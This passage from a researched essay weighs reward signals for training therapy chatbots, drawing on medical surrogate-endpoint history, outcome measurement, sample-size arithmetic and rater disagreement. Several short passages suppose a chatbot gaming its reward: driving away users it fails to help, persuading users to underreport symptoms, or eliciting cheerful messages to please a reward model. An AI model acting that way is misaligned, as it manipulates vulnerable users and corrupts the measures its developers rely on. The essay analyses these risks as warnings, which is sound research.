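Checking the second and fourth conditions requires a trial that measures the true outcome, so the surrogate saves no time in the first such trial. Researchers can never fully prove the fourth condition, because they could always miss a small remaining effect. Even a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for the next, which may have different side effects. Similarly, a developer who had checked the CTRS against recovery for one version of a chatbot would have only partial evidence about the next version.

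### Heart drugs that worked on the surrogate

People who have frequent irregular beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Doctors first gave each patient one of three drugs to see whether it suppressed the irregular beats, and it did in about 75% of the first 2,309 patients. Only patients who had responded by this surrogate measure were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

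The table gives the deaths after an average of ten months for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths, 8.3% against 3.5%, highly significant. It amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped testing both drugs early but continued with the third, moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account, they stopped that too because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

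If irregular beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have made no difference to deaths. This is mistaken causation, the form of Goodhart's law in which the expected gain is zero. The extra deaths mean that the drugs also did harm in some other way, and the researchers did not know how. Without a placebo group, a doctor who saw a patient die would naturally have blamed the heart attack.

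### Amyloid, a mechanism still in dispute

Experts still disagree about what causes Alzheimer's disease, as they do about how psychotherapy works. A protein called amyloid builds up into plaques in patients' brains years before symptoms appear. Many researchers think that amyloid sets off the disease and that removing it should slow the decline. Others accept that it has some early role but point out that the amount of plaque is only weakly related to how well a patient can think. Tangles of another protein, tau, match the symptoms better.

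Biogen tested its plaque-removing drug aducanumab in two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Plaques shrank in both. Patients on the drug declined more slowly on all four clinical measures in EMERGE, but ENGAGE missed its clinical goals. The US regulator's outside advisers voted on whether the evidence as a whole supported the drug's effectiveness. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the regulator's statistical analyst saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug worked.

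The FDA, the US regulator, approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used a procedure for serious diseases that accepts a surrogate "reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit", in this case the reduction in plaque, on condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. One argument for this approach is that people with Alzheimer's had few treatments and would have declined while waiting for another trial. But the approval relied on the disputed link between reducing plaque and helping patients, when two trials had produced conflicting results about it. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

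Two later antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, have done better. In lecanemab's main trial, patients on the drug got worse by 1.21 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale of dementia severity, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. Supporters describe this as 27% slower decline, while sceptics point out that a family might not notice a difference of 0.45 points.

In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, a review of 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. It concludes that the drugs had a trivial effect on thinking and on the severity of dementia, and that research should turn to other mechanisms. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) gives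 the pooled effects as 0.11 standard deviations for thinking and 0.12 for severity. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, though it was often visible only on a scan.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to pooling the trials. Twelve of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested drugs now in use. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that averaging failures with successes would inevitably make the successes look weak. The World Dementia Council adds that many older trials enrolled people without confirming that they had amyloid in the brain, so some participants had nothing for the drug to remove. The review also stops at 18 months, whereas Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) reports that lecanemab's effect may last for five years. But Robert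 Howard, also of University College London, said that even the individual trials had found benefits of only about 2% of the tests' range.

The critics are right that a pooled average can't tell a doctor whether to prescribe lecanemab. It is also a poor test of amyloid as a surrogate, because some of the drugs hardly reduced it. A better test is whether treatments that remove more amyloid also slow decline more. Researchers applied this test to earlier trials, using random assignment to rule out other explanations. They estimated that each 0.1-unit drop on the amyloid scan improved scores on a 30-point memory and thinking test by 0.03 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.12, so the true effect could have been zero.

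Newer evidence looks more favourable. epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer’s progression* (2025) summarises an analysis of 1,582 people in donanemab's main trial. The researchers sorted participants into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment began, and these levels accounted for 87% of the variation between groups in how fast dementia progressed. But averaging over about 158 people per group removes most of the individual variation, so a correlation of only about 0.2 between individuals' amyloid levels and their rates of progression would be enough to produce that figure. Participants were also not randomly assigned to reach a low amyloid level, and those who did may have had milder disease to begin with.

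Meanwhile, the rival theory has had some success. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports interim results for diranersen, which targets tau. After 96 weeks, people on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. This was a mid-stage trial, and the figure is for the dose that looked best, so a larger trial may well find a smaller effect. Even if the result holds up, it won't show that amyloid is irrelevant, because amyloid could trigger the damage from tau.

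### Why viral load worked for HIV

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is among the most successful surrogates in medicine. In a long-running American study of men with HIV, 8% of the quarter with the lowest viral load developed AIDS within five years, compared with 62% of the quarter with the highest. Predicting AIDS would not alone have been enough to make viral load a good surrogate, since irregular heartbeats also predicted deaths.

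The rest of the evidence came from trials. In ACTG 320, reported in 1997, doctors added a third drug to the usual two. The combination lowered viral load much further, and 6% of patients taking it developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two drugs. Drugs that attack the virus in different ways gave similar results, which made it unlikely that the benefit came from a side effect of one drug. Later, in the SMART trial, researchers had half of the 5,472 participants stop treatment whenever their immune cell counts were high enough, which let the virus return. Those participants were 2.6 times as likely to die or develop a serious infection linked to AIDS as those who stayed on treatment.

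HIV researchers had also hoped to rely on a surrogate that turned out to mislead them, the count of CD4 cells, which are immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial, people who started the drug zidovudine immediately had higher CD4 counts than people who waited, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited. So a theory that is right about the disease can still suggest a poor measure. Viral load has limits too. HIV can become resistant to a drug, so a brief fall in viral load is much less informative than a lasting one.

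Viral load had two advantages over plaque and irregular beats. HIV causes AIDS, and a blood test measures the virus itself rather than something that tends to accompany it. The trials also counted illnesses and deaths, so researchers could see whether larger falls in viral load brought larger benefits before regulators relied on viral load alone. Comparable evidence for the CTRS would be randomised trials in which developers raised a chatbot's score in several ways and patients recovered more whenever the score rose more.

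## Can the reward measure patients' improvement directly instead?

A developer who can't tell whether technique or the relationship helps people improve could avoid the question by rewarding the chatbot when its users recover. If the reward were the fall in a user's PHQ-9 score over eight weeks, training would favour anything that lowers the score, including questioning beliefs, offering sympathy, or something neither theory mentions. Outcome rewards could therefore work even if every existing theory of therapy is wrong, which is the best argument for them.

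In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) recommend rewarding outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists. For example, a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring each layout's area and power consumption, whereas judging the design steps would take detailed expert knowledge. In the paper's experiment with school mathematics, models trained only on whether the final answer was right got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for models trained to imitate people's worked solutions.

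But 19.8% of the correct solutions from models trained on final answers used faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% from the other models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* calls such false positives the main weakness of checking only final answers. False positives are probably much more common in therapy, because people can recover after a series of unhelpful replies.

### Waiting for people to get better

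*TherapyGym*'s main training run took less than five hours, but measuring whether patients improve can take weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes a 2025 trial of the chatbot Therabot in which researchers assessed people after four and eight weeks. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) waited 12 weeks for the main results of a trial of the chatbot Kai. A developer who needed eight weeks of results before each update could make about six updates a year.

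Measuring sooner would give faster feedback, but a PHQ-9 score after three days is only a surrogate for being well months later. A supporter of CBT might expect homework to feel like a chore in the first week and help later, while sympathy comforts people at once. A developer who rewards early improvement is therefore assuming that this theory is wrong, perhaps without noticing.

GRPO compares several replies to the same message, and this advantage is also lost with real patients. Software can run four different conversations with a simulated patient from the same starting point, but a real patient goes through the next eight weeks only once. The developer has to compare each patient with other people, who differ in many ways that affect recovery.

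### One score for two hundred messages

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that users of the chatbot Kai averaged 18.6 messages a week, or about 223 over the 12 weeks. If Kai answered each message and a user's PHQ-9 score then fell by four points, the developer would have to work out which of the 223 replies had helped.

In principle, enough data can solve this problem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a simple method that looks for a score for each step such that the scores in each conversation add up to its total. They prove that the resulting error in estimating how good a new policy is grows no faster than

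H^(3/2) × √(C/N),

apart from a term that depends on how many scoring rules the method considers. H is the number of steps and N is the number of conversations. C measures how much more often the new policy takes any particular step, in any particular situation, than the policy that produced the data. For a given error, N therefore has to grow at most with the cube of H. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from marks for each step.

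Because the formula cubes the number of replies, going from 10 replies to 223 multiplies the number of conversations it calls for by about 11,000, though this is an upper limit and the actual number could be much lower. The proof also assumes that the total is exactly the sum of what the steps contributed, whereas a PHQ-9 score also reflects events outside therapy, such as a new job or a bad cold.

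As a rough calculation, suppose the 223 replies together account for 5% of the variation in how much people improve, and all matter equally. Each reply then accounts for about 0.02% of the variation, a correlation of 0.015. Detecting a signal that weak would take about 35,000 patients.

Some failures can't be traced to a particular reply. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether an attempt at a task had succeeded, rewarding only the final verdict, and then tested whether they had become better at finding the first wrong step. They improved, but the gains were smaller and less even for tasks carried out by AI agents than for mathematics. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, which leaves no wrong step to find, and a chatbot that never asks about a patient's drinking fails in the same way.

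Crediting habits is more practical than crediting single replies. If one version of the chatbot regularly asks for evidence and another doesn't, the small effects of those questions add up over 12 weeks. The developer can then compare the two versions, which requires fewer patients than comparing single replies, but still many.

### People who recover anyway and people who disappear

Among Therabot's users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% by the end of the trial. Some of these users would have improved without it, because depressive episodes often pass and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Rewarding the chatbot for the whole 51% would credit it with improvement it did not cause.

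Randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot solves part of this problem, since about as many people in each group will recover on their own. These recoveries still make a real difference between the versions harder to detect. Without random assignment, the version that attracts milder cases will get the higher reward.

Users who leave are harder to deal with. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned people to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or neither for three weeks, and only 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey. People who started with a better opinion of AI were more likely to complete it. In the Kai trial, about 35% of each group was lost at follow-up, according to *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* in Psychiatric News.

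Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users improve by five points and 40 don't improve at all, for an average of 3.0. If 30 of those 40 give up before the survey, the average among the remaining 70 rises to 4.3. A chatbot trained on that average could earn more reward by driving away the people it fails to help. The developer could count everyone who leaves as unimproved, which would bring the average back to 3.0. But some people leave because they feel better, and under that rule the chatbot would earn more reward by keeping them from leaving.

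### Questionnaires that the chatbot can influence

Uesato and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for total user satisfaction may influence users to want things that are easier to provide. They suggest that scoring each action separately removes this incentive, because a later change in what users want would not raise the score of the action that caused it. Rewarding a chatbot for an eight-week PHQ-9 score would leave a similar incentive in place, because the chatbot could lower the score by persuading people that constant tiredness is normal and not worth mentioning.

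In therapy, it is hard to say which influences on a patient's answers are illegitimate. CBT teaches people to describe themselves less harshly, so a woman who has stopped calling herself a failure may have recovered or may only have learned to give answers that score better. Her questionnaire would look the same either way. An interviewer who doesn't know which chatbot she used could probe further, and records of whether she has gone back to work are also harder to influence. Both cost more than a questionnaire, and Kuta and Shoshani and colleagues relied on participants' self-reports.

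### Which improvement counts

Someone also has to choose what to measure. Kuta used four scales, and the table gives the benefit on each in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favour the chatbot named first.

| Outcome | Therapy chatbot and no chatbot | ChatGPT and no chatbot | Therapy chatbot and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
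| Severity of depression and impairment | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Wellbeing | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

The therapy chatbot comes out slightly ahead on the first three and ChatGPT on wellbeing. These differences could easily be due to chance, but an algorithm that used these numbers as rewards would still favour whichever chatbot did better on the chosen scale. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, cites a meta-analysis that, like this trial, found larger effects on depression. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations but had small or non-significant effects on anxiety, stress and wellbeing.

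Choosing which outcome to measure is partly a question of values, such as whether it matters more that a patient feels less sad or that she sees her friends again. But the therapies also aim at different outcomes. An ACT therapist wants patients to live well alongside painful thoughts, so a patient who still has the thoughts but has gone back to her friends is a success in ACT and a partial failure on a symptom scale. Choosing the symptom scale therefore favours some therapies over others before training starts. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring several outcomes, but then has to decide how much each one counts.

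### How many patients it takes to compare two chatbots

The formula given earlier for the size of a therapy trial also applies to two versions of a chatbot. If they differ by d standard deviations, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table converts d into points using the standard deviation from Kuta's trial, about 5.7 points on the PHQ-9. The last column allows for losing 35% of patients, as in the Kai trial.

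| Difference | PHQ-9 points | Patients per group | Recruits per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 63 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | about 390 | about 600 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | about 1,570 | about 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | about 6,280 | about 9,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many patients. If patients' depression scores at the start correlate with their final scores at 0.6, adjusting for the starting scores lets the developer use 36% fewer patients. Recruiting more people can't fully correct for dropout, because those who stay may differ from those who leave.

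A single comparison is feasible, but training involves many. Checking 20 successive versions, each 0.1 standard deviations better than the last, would take 20 × 3,140 = 62,800 patients even without dropouts, and about three years at eight weeks per check. A company with millions of users could find enough patients, but it would still have to wait eight weeks each time to see whether they improved.

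Training can work without every comparison being statistically significant, because the errors in different updates partly cancel. But there must be enough patients overall for the differences between versions to outweigh the differences between people.

### What trials of AI therapy show about cause

Trials of existing chatbots measure patients' improvement, so their results might already favour one theory of what causes benefit. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to the chatbot Therabot or a waiting list. According to The Dartmouth's *Q&A with professor Nicholas Jacobson who conducted a clinical trial* (2025), users spent about six hours with Therabot on average and improved more than people on the waiting list, who were free to seek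 other therapy.

Therabot's users got CBT techniques, but also attention, daily prompts and a reason to expect improvement, so both T1 and T2 predict that they would do better than people who got none of these from the study. The researchers intended this mix, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes them on combining "evidence-based techniques and important nonspecific factors". The Mental Elf, a website that summarises research, lists three reasons they suggest for Therabot's success: it drew on proven therapies, people could use it whenever they wanted, and it held natural, personal conversations. Proven therapies fit T1, personal conversation is closer to T2, and constant access fits neither.

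Kuta's comparison of ChatGPT with a solution-focused therapy chatbot comes closer to testing the effect of technique. Solution-focused therapy helps people find small steps towards what they want. Both chatbot groups improved more on the PHQ-9 than people without a chatbot, by 2.7 and 2.5 points, but the usual threshold for a change that matters to patients is about 3.3 points. The two chatbot groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

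The trial was far too small to show that the chatbots work equally well, so it is weak support for common factors. Only 104 of its 147 participants used either chatbot, and the interval for the difference between them runs from 0.39 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.46 in the therapy chatbot's. Kuta planned the trial as a pilot able to detect a difference of 1.24. Even if two chatbots were exactly equal, showing that they are within 0.2 of each other would take about 430 people per group.

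ChatGPT was also a poor stand-in for therapy without technique, because Kuta asked people to talk to it as if it were a therapy chatbot, and it may well have suggested exercises from CBT or solution-focused therapy. In addition, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions, compared with 39% of the therapy chatbot group. The therapy chatbot may have helped more per session but lost that advantage because people used it less.

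Shoshani and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 995 distressed students in Israel. They assigned 336 to Kai, 331 to weekly group therapy with licensed psychologists and 328 to a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored 2.17 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the therapy group and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list. Group therapy therefore had no detectable effect on anxiety, so Kai outperformed a treatment that was not working. For depression, Kai did better than the waiting list but not group therapy.

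*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the group sessions taught coping strategies similar to Kai's. But Kai also offered private conversation at any hour, daily check-ins and journaling tools, and any of these could explain the gap in results. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that technique matters little. The lead researcher, who is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, suspects that immediate help is what counts, because anxiety builds up when no therapist is available.

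The trial also measured users' alliance with the chatbot. Users who felt a stronger alliance used Kai more (a standardised coefficient of 0.31), and those who used it more improved more (−0.58, where negative means fewer symptoms). ReachMD reports the product of the two, −0.18, as the indirect effect of alliance on symptoms. This analysis has the same problem as studies of human therapists. The researchers did not randomly assign the alliance or the amount of use, so students who were already improving may have liked Kai more and used it more.

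The most direct evidence about CBT skill comes from Limbic, a company that makes mental health software. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) had 227 people each talk to an ordinary language model, the same kind of model with Limbic's clinical reasoning software added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing their source. The models with Limbic's software scored 43% higher than the ordinary ones and outscored the therapists.

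As with *TherapyGym*, these marks do not show that anyone recovered. But the researchers also examined records of 8,920 people who used Limbic's app outside the experiment. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the clinical reasoning recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

That difference would strongly support rewarding CBT skill if the extra exposure caused it, but nobody randomly assigned the exposure. The software does more clinical reasoning during structured therapeutic sessions, and people who choose and finish those sessions may be more motivated or less ill. Limbic could test whether the exposure causes the difference by randomly assigning the amount of clinical reasoning while keeping everything else about the app the same.

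### Using outcomes to check a process reward

Outcomes are too slow and noisy to score each reply directly, but a developer can, for example, train a reward model to predict them and use its predictions to score replies. Uesato and colleagues did this in mathematics. To their surprise, the reward model's scores matched people's ratings of the reasoning steps more closely than they matched the correctness of the final answers, even though the model was trained only on final answers. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with faulty reasoning was 12.4% when they trained directly on final answers and 5.5% when they trained on the reward model's scores.

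They expect less of this benefit in other fields, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong in mathematics but not elsewhere. In therapy, the easiest way to predict recovery from a transcript may be to check whether the patient already sounds cheerful. A reward model that learned this would train the chatbot to elicit cheerful messages.

Jia and colleagues prove that scoring each reply by its advantage avoids this problem in theory. The advantage is how much the reply raises the expected outcome above what the policy would usually achieve from that point in the conversation. A cheerful patient has a high expected outcome whatever the chatbot does, so subtracting the usual outcome removes the credit for her good mood. Estimating the advantage directly means restarting the conversation many times from the same point, which is possible only with simulated patients. But a simulated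 patient recovers according to the theory its designers wrote into it, so an outcome reward from simulated patients would be R1 or R2 again.

Real outcomes are more useful as an occasional check. Zhou and colleagues note that little research has examined whether reward models for counselling capture long-term goals. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) offers a general method for such checks. A cheap judge scores everything, and a more trusted but expensive measure scores a small sample. The method uses this sample to convert the judge's scores into estimates of the trusted measure, then tests on a small sample from each new policy whether the conversion still holds.

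They tried this on 4,961 prompts with five policies. With trusted scores for only 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. It also flagged a policy they had included as an adversarial test. Confidence intervals computed from the judge's unconverted scores never contained the true value. Trusted scores for patients would be much noisier and take weeks to arrive, so the method would probably work less well for therapy.

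The developer of a therapy chatbot could train it on CTRS scores, then randomly assign patients to the old or new version. Suppose earlier trials suggest that each 0.1 rise in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowers PHQ-9 scores by 0.7 points. A version that scores 0.4 higher should then lower them by 2.8 points more than the old one. If the difference is only 0.3 points, and the trial is large enough to rule out 2.8, the earlier estimate doesn't hold for the new version. The developer would have to recalibrate the reward, for example by giving less weight to skills whose scores rose without helping patients.

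The earlier trials also have to assign versions at random, because in ordinary records, patients who are easier to treat could make high scores look beneficial, as they may have in Limbic's data.

Checking less often also requires fewer patients. If each of ten updates adds 0.05 standard deviations of benefit and every update is checked separately, each check needs about 6,280 patients per group. Comparing the original chatbot with the version after all ten updates needs only 63 per group, because the difference is ten times as large. But if the result were disappointing, it would be unclear which update went wrong, or whether the fault lay in the theory behind the CTRS or in the judge that applied it.

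## Can the ratings of experts or users replace knowledge of the cause?

A psychiatrist or user can rate a chatbot's reply within a minute, while patients take weeks to recover. These ratings could guide a developer even if nobody can explain why some replies help, but only if higher-rated replies tend to help people more. Where raters disagree, the developer also needs a way to tell whose judgement to trust.

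### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and had four language models answer each one. Three psychiatrists, who didn't know which model had written which reply, marked all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going over the scales together and comparing practice marks.

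The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The table gives the reliability of a single psychiatrist's marks and of the three psychiatrists' average. Reliability is roughly the share of variation in the marks that comes from real differences between replies. By the convention the researchers use, reliability below 0.40 is poor. The other columns show each psychiatrist's average mark. On the two harm scales, 5 means no harm.

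| Quality | One rater | Average of three | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
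| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where a bad reply could do the most damage. Their marks for these replies differed from the group's mean by 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD, though this difference is small.

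Interviews afterwards suggested some reasons. Rater A considered whether each reply could hurt someone, and passed most that could not. Rater B wanted replies that would lead people to seek help, and worried that someone who got a safe but cold answer would close the chat and never try again. Rater C stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another, and wanted the chatbot to state its limits explicitly. Jafari and colleagues describe these as three coherent clinical outlooks: safety first, engagement, and cultural context. They doubt that more discussion would have produced agreement, because a rater would have had to give up a defensible philosophy.

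Three raters are too few to support that conclusion. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so we can't tell whether a rating reflects the outlook or the psychiatrist's personal habits. No one rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

The most striking result could also come from differences in how the raters read the rubric. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 for boundaries, while Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. The rubric describes a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and it requires at least a partial disclaimer for any mark of 3 or above. Rater C was surprised at how few replies mentioned being an AI, and may have read the rubric more literally. Clearer wording might have brought the marks closer together.

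Some of this disagreement would not affect training. The reliability statistic counts a constant one-point gap between two raters as disagreement. But GRPO compares replies to the same message, so a constant gap cancels out as long as the same people mark all of those replies. Rater C's marks for boundaries were nearly all the same, so they would barely influence which reply scored highest.

The three outlooks don't correspond to T1 and T2 either. All three psychiatrists practise CBT alongside other therapies, and their outlooks mix beliefs about cause with values. So the study is good evidence that experts who share a rubric can persistently disagree, but not that they disagree about what causes benefit.

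### Larger groups of clinicians

OpenAI reports higher agreement from a project in which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two clinicians who each approved 70% of replies at random would agree on 58% of them. Agreeing on a yes or no is also easier than agreeing on a score from 1 to 5. The clinicians who rated CTRS skills for *TherapyGym* agreed well on homework and poorly on guided discovery.

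A much larger sample comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models answer health questions, for which doctors judged whether replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in their overall leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, which is hard to reconcile with the large gaps between Jafari and colleagues' three raters.

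The doctors split on 28% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13% of clear cases and 13% of cases in which medicine itself was uncertain. Rater B had described the same lack of context as a problem with single replies, because each psychiatrist has to imagine the reader and may imagine someone different. Giving raters more of the conversation might help, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

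Rival theories could still affect these ratings, because a CBT clinician and a supporter of common factors can be equally lenient overall but prefer opposite replies. The HealthBench doctors also judged whether a reply met a criterion, whereas the dispute over therapy is about which criteria to write. For example, two clinicians can agree that a chatbot asked for evidence but disagree about whether it should have.

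A model's agreement with doctors is no evidence that the doctors are right about what helps. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared doctors' HealthBench judgements using F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Doctors scored 0.672 against one another, and an automated grader scored 0.698 against the doctors, so the grader can stand in for a doctor at much lower cost.

OpenAI's more recent methods settle disagreements before anyone scores a reply. For *HealthBench Professional*, a benchmark built from clinicians' own conversations with ChatGPT, three or more doctors wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 replies, and their feedback becomes rubrics. These methods should catch many factual errors and missed emergencies. But when a cause is disputed, the final rubric contains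 only the view that prevailed, so a developer who reads it can't see the disagreement.

### What an average of rival opinions rewards

Averaging more raters makes the result more reliable. If one rater's marks have reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For boundaries, where r is 0.087, it would take 32 psychiatrists for their average ratings to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is conventionally considered excellent. Another 32 from the same pool would give much the same averages. But averaging removes only random errors, so the averages would still mix whatever theories the raters held.

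Averaging psychiatrists' ratings can produce a standard that none of them holds. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4 for boundaries, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. The two marks for those 163 replies average 3, which the rubric describes as a partial disclaimer from a chatbot that is still mildly over-directive.

Training then favours the replies with the highest combined ratings. Suppose two clinicians rate replies to the woman who thinks her friends are sick of her. The CBT clinician gives 5 to a reply that asks for evidence and 1 to a sympathetic one, and the other clinician does the reverse, so each reply averages 3. A third reply, with one line of sympathy and one token question, gets 3.5 from both. Training would favour this third reply, although neither clinician would have chosen it.

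The winning reply could be a sensible hedge if 3.5 is a fair estimate of its benefit under either theory. But a question that the chatbot never follows up may change no beliefs, and a single line of sympathy may build no trust. If so, the reply is useless under both theories. The theories also got equal weight because one clinician of each kind was hired, and a rating form alone is not enough to weight them by the evidence for each.

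### How a reward model counts votes

Developers often train reward models on choices between pairs of replies, and these choices contain less information than scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when the choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that influences the rater but is unavailable to the reward model, such as the rater's theory of therapy.

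They prove that, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, standard training ranks replies by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the replies it could be compared with. Standard training therefore combines the raters' preferences by a voting rule, whether or not the developer intended it to.

One example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the poorer minority, the information could be decisive. Students would benefit on average from seeing it, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because most users mildly prefer not to see it.

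The table applies this to therapy, with invented marks out of 5. Here 60% of raters favour CBT and 40% favour the relationship. The last two columns show how often each reply wins when raters compare only the question and the sympathy, and when they compare all three replies.

| Reply | CBT raters | Other raters | Average mark | Wins, two replies | Wins, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 60% | 60% |
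| Offers sympathy | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 40% | 70% |
| Says her friends surely miss her | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | – | 20% |

When raters choose between two replies, the question wins even though its average mark is a full point lower than the sympathetic reply's, because a choice shows which reply a rater preferred but not by how much. Adding the reassuring reply makes the sympathetic one win, although no rater has changed their mind about the original two. The reward therefore depends partly on which other replies were in the pool.

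The result can also depend on whether raters report their preferences honestly. If the CBT raters pretended to prefer the reassurance to the sympathy, sympathy's share would fall to 40% and their favourite would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting is known for giving people an incentive to misreport their preferences, and clinicians committed to one school of therapy might well do so.

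Choices between pairs recover the order of the average benefits if hidden influences act like random noise, independent and with the same distribution for every reply. A theory of the cause doesn't act like that, because it raises the marks of some replies and lowers those of others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the averages from comparisons alone, however many there are. Asking for marks instead of choices would avoid this problem, but the developer would again be averaging opinions about the cause.

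### Asking users instead

Users know how a reply made them feel, which experts can't observe. There are also many of them, and they don't need a theory of depression to say whether a conversation helped.

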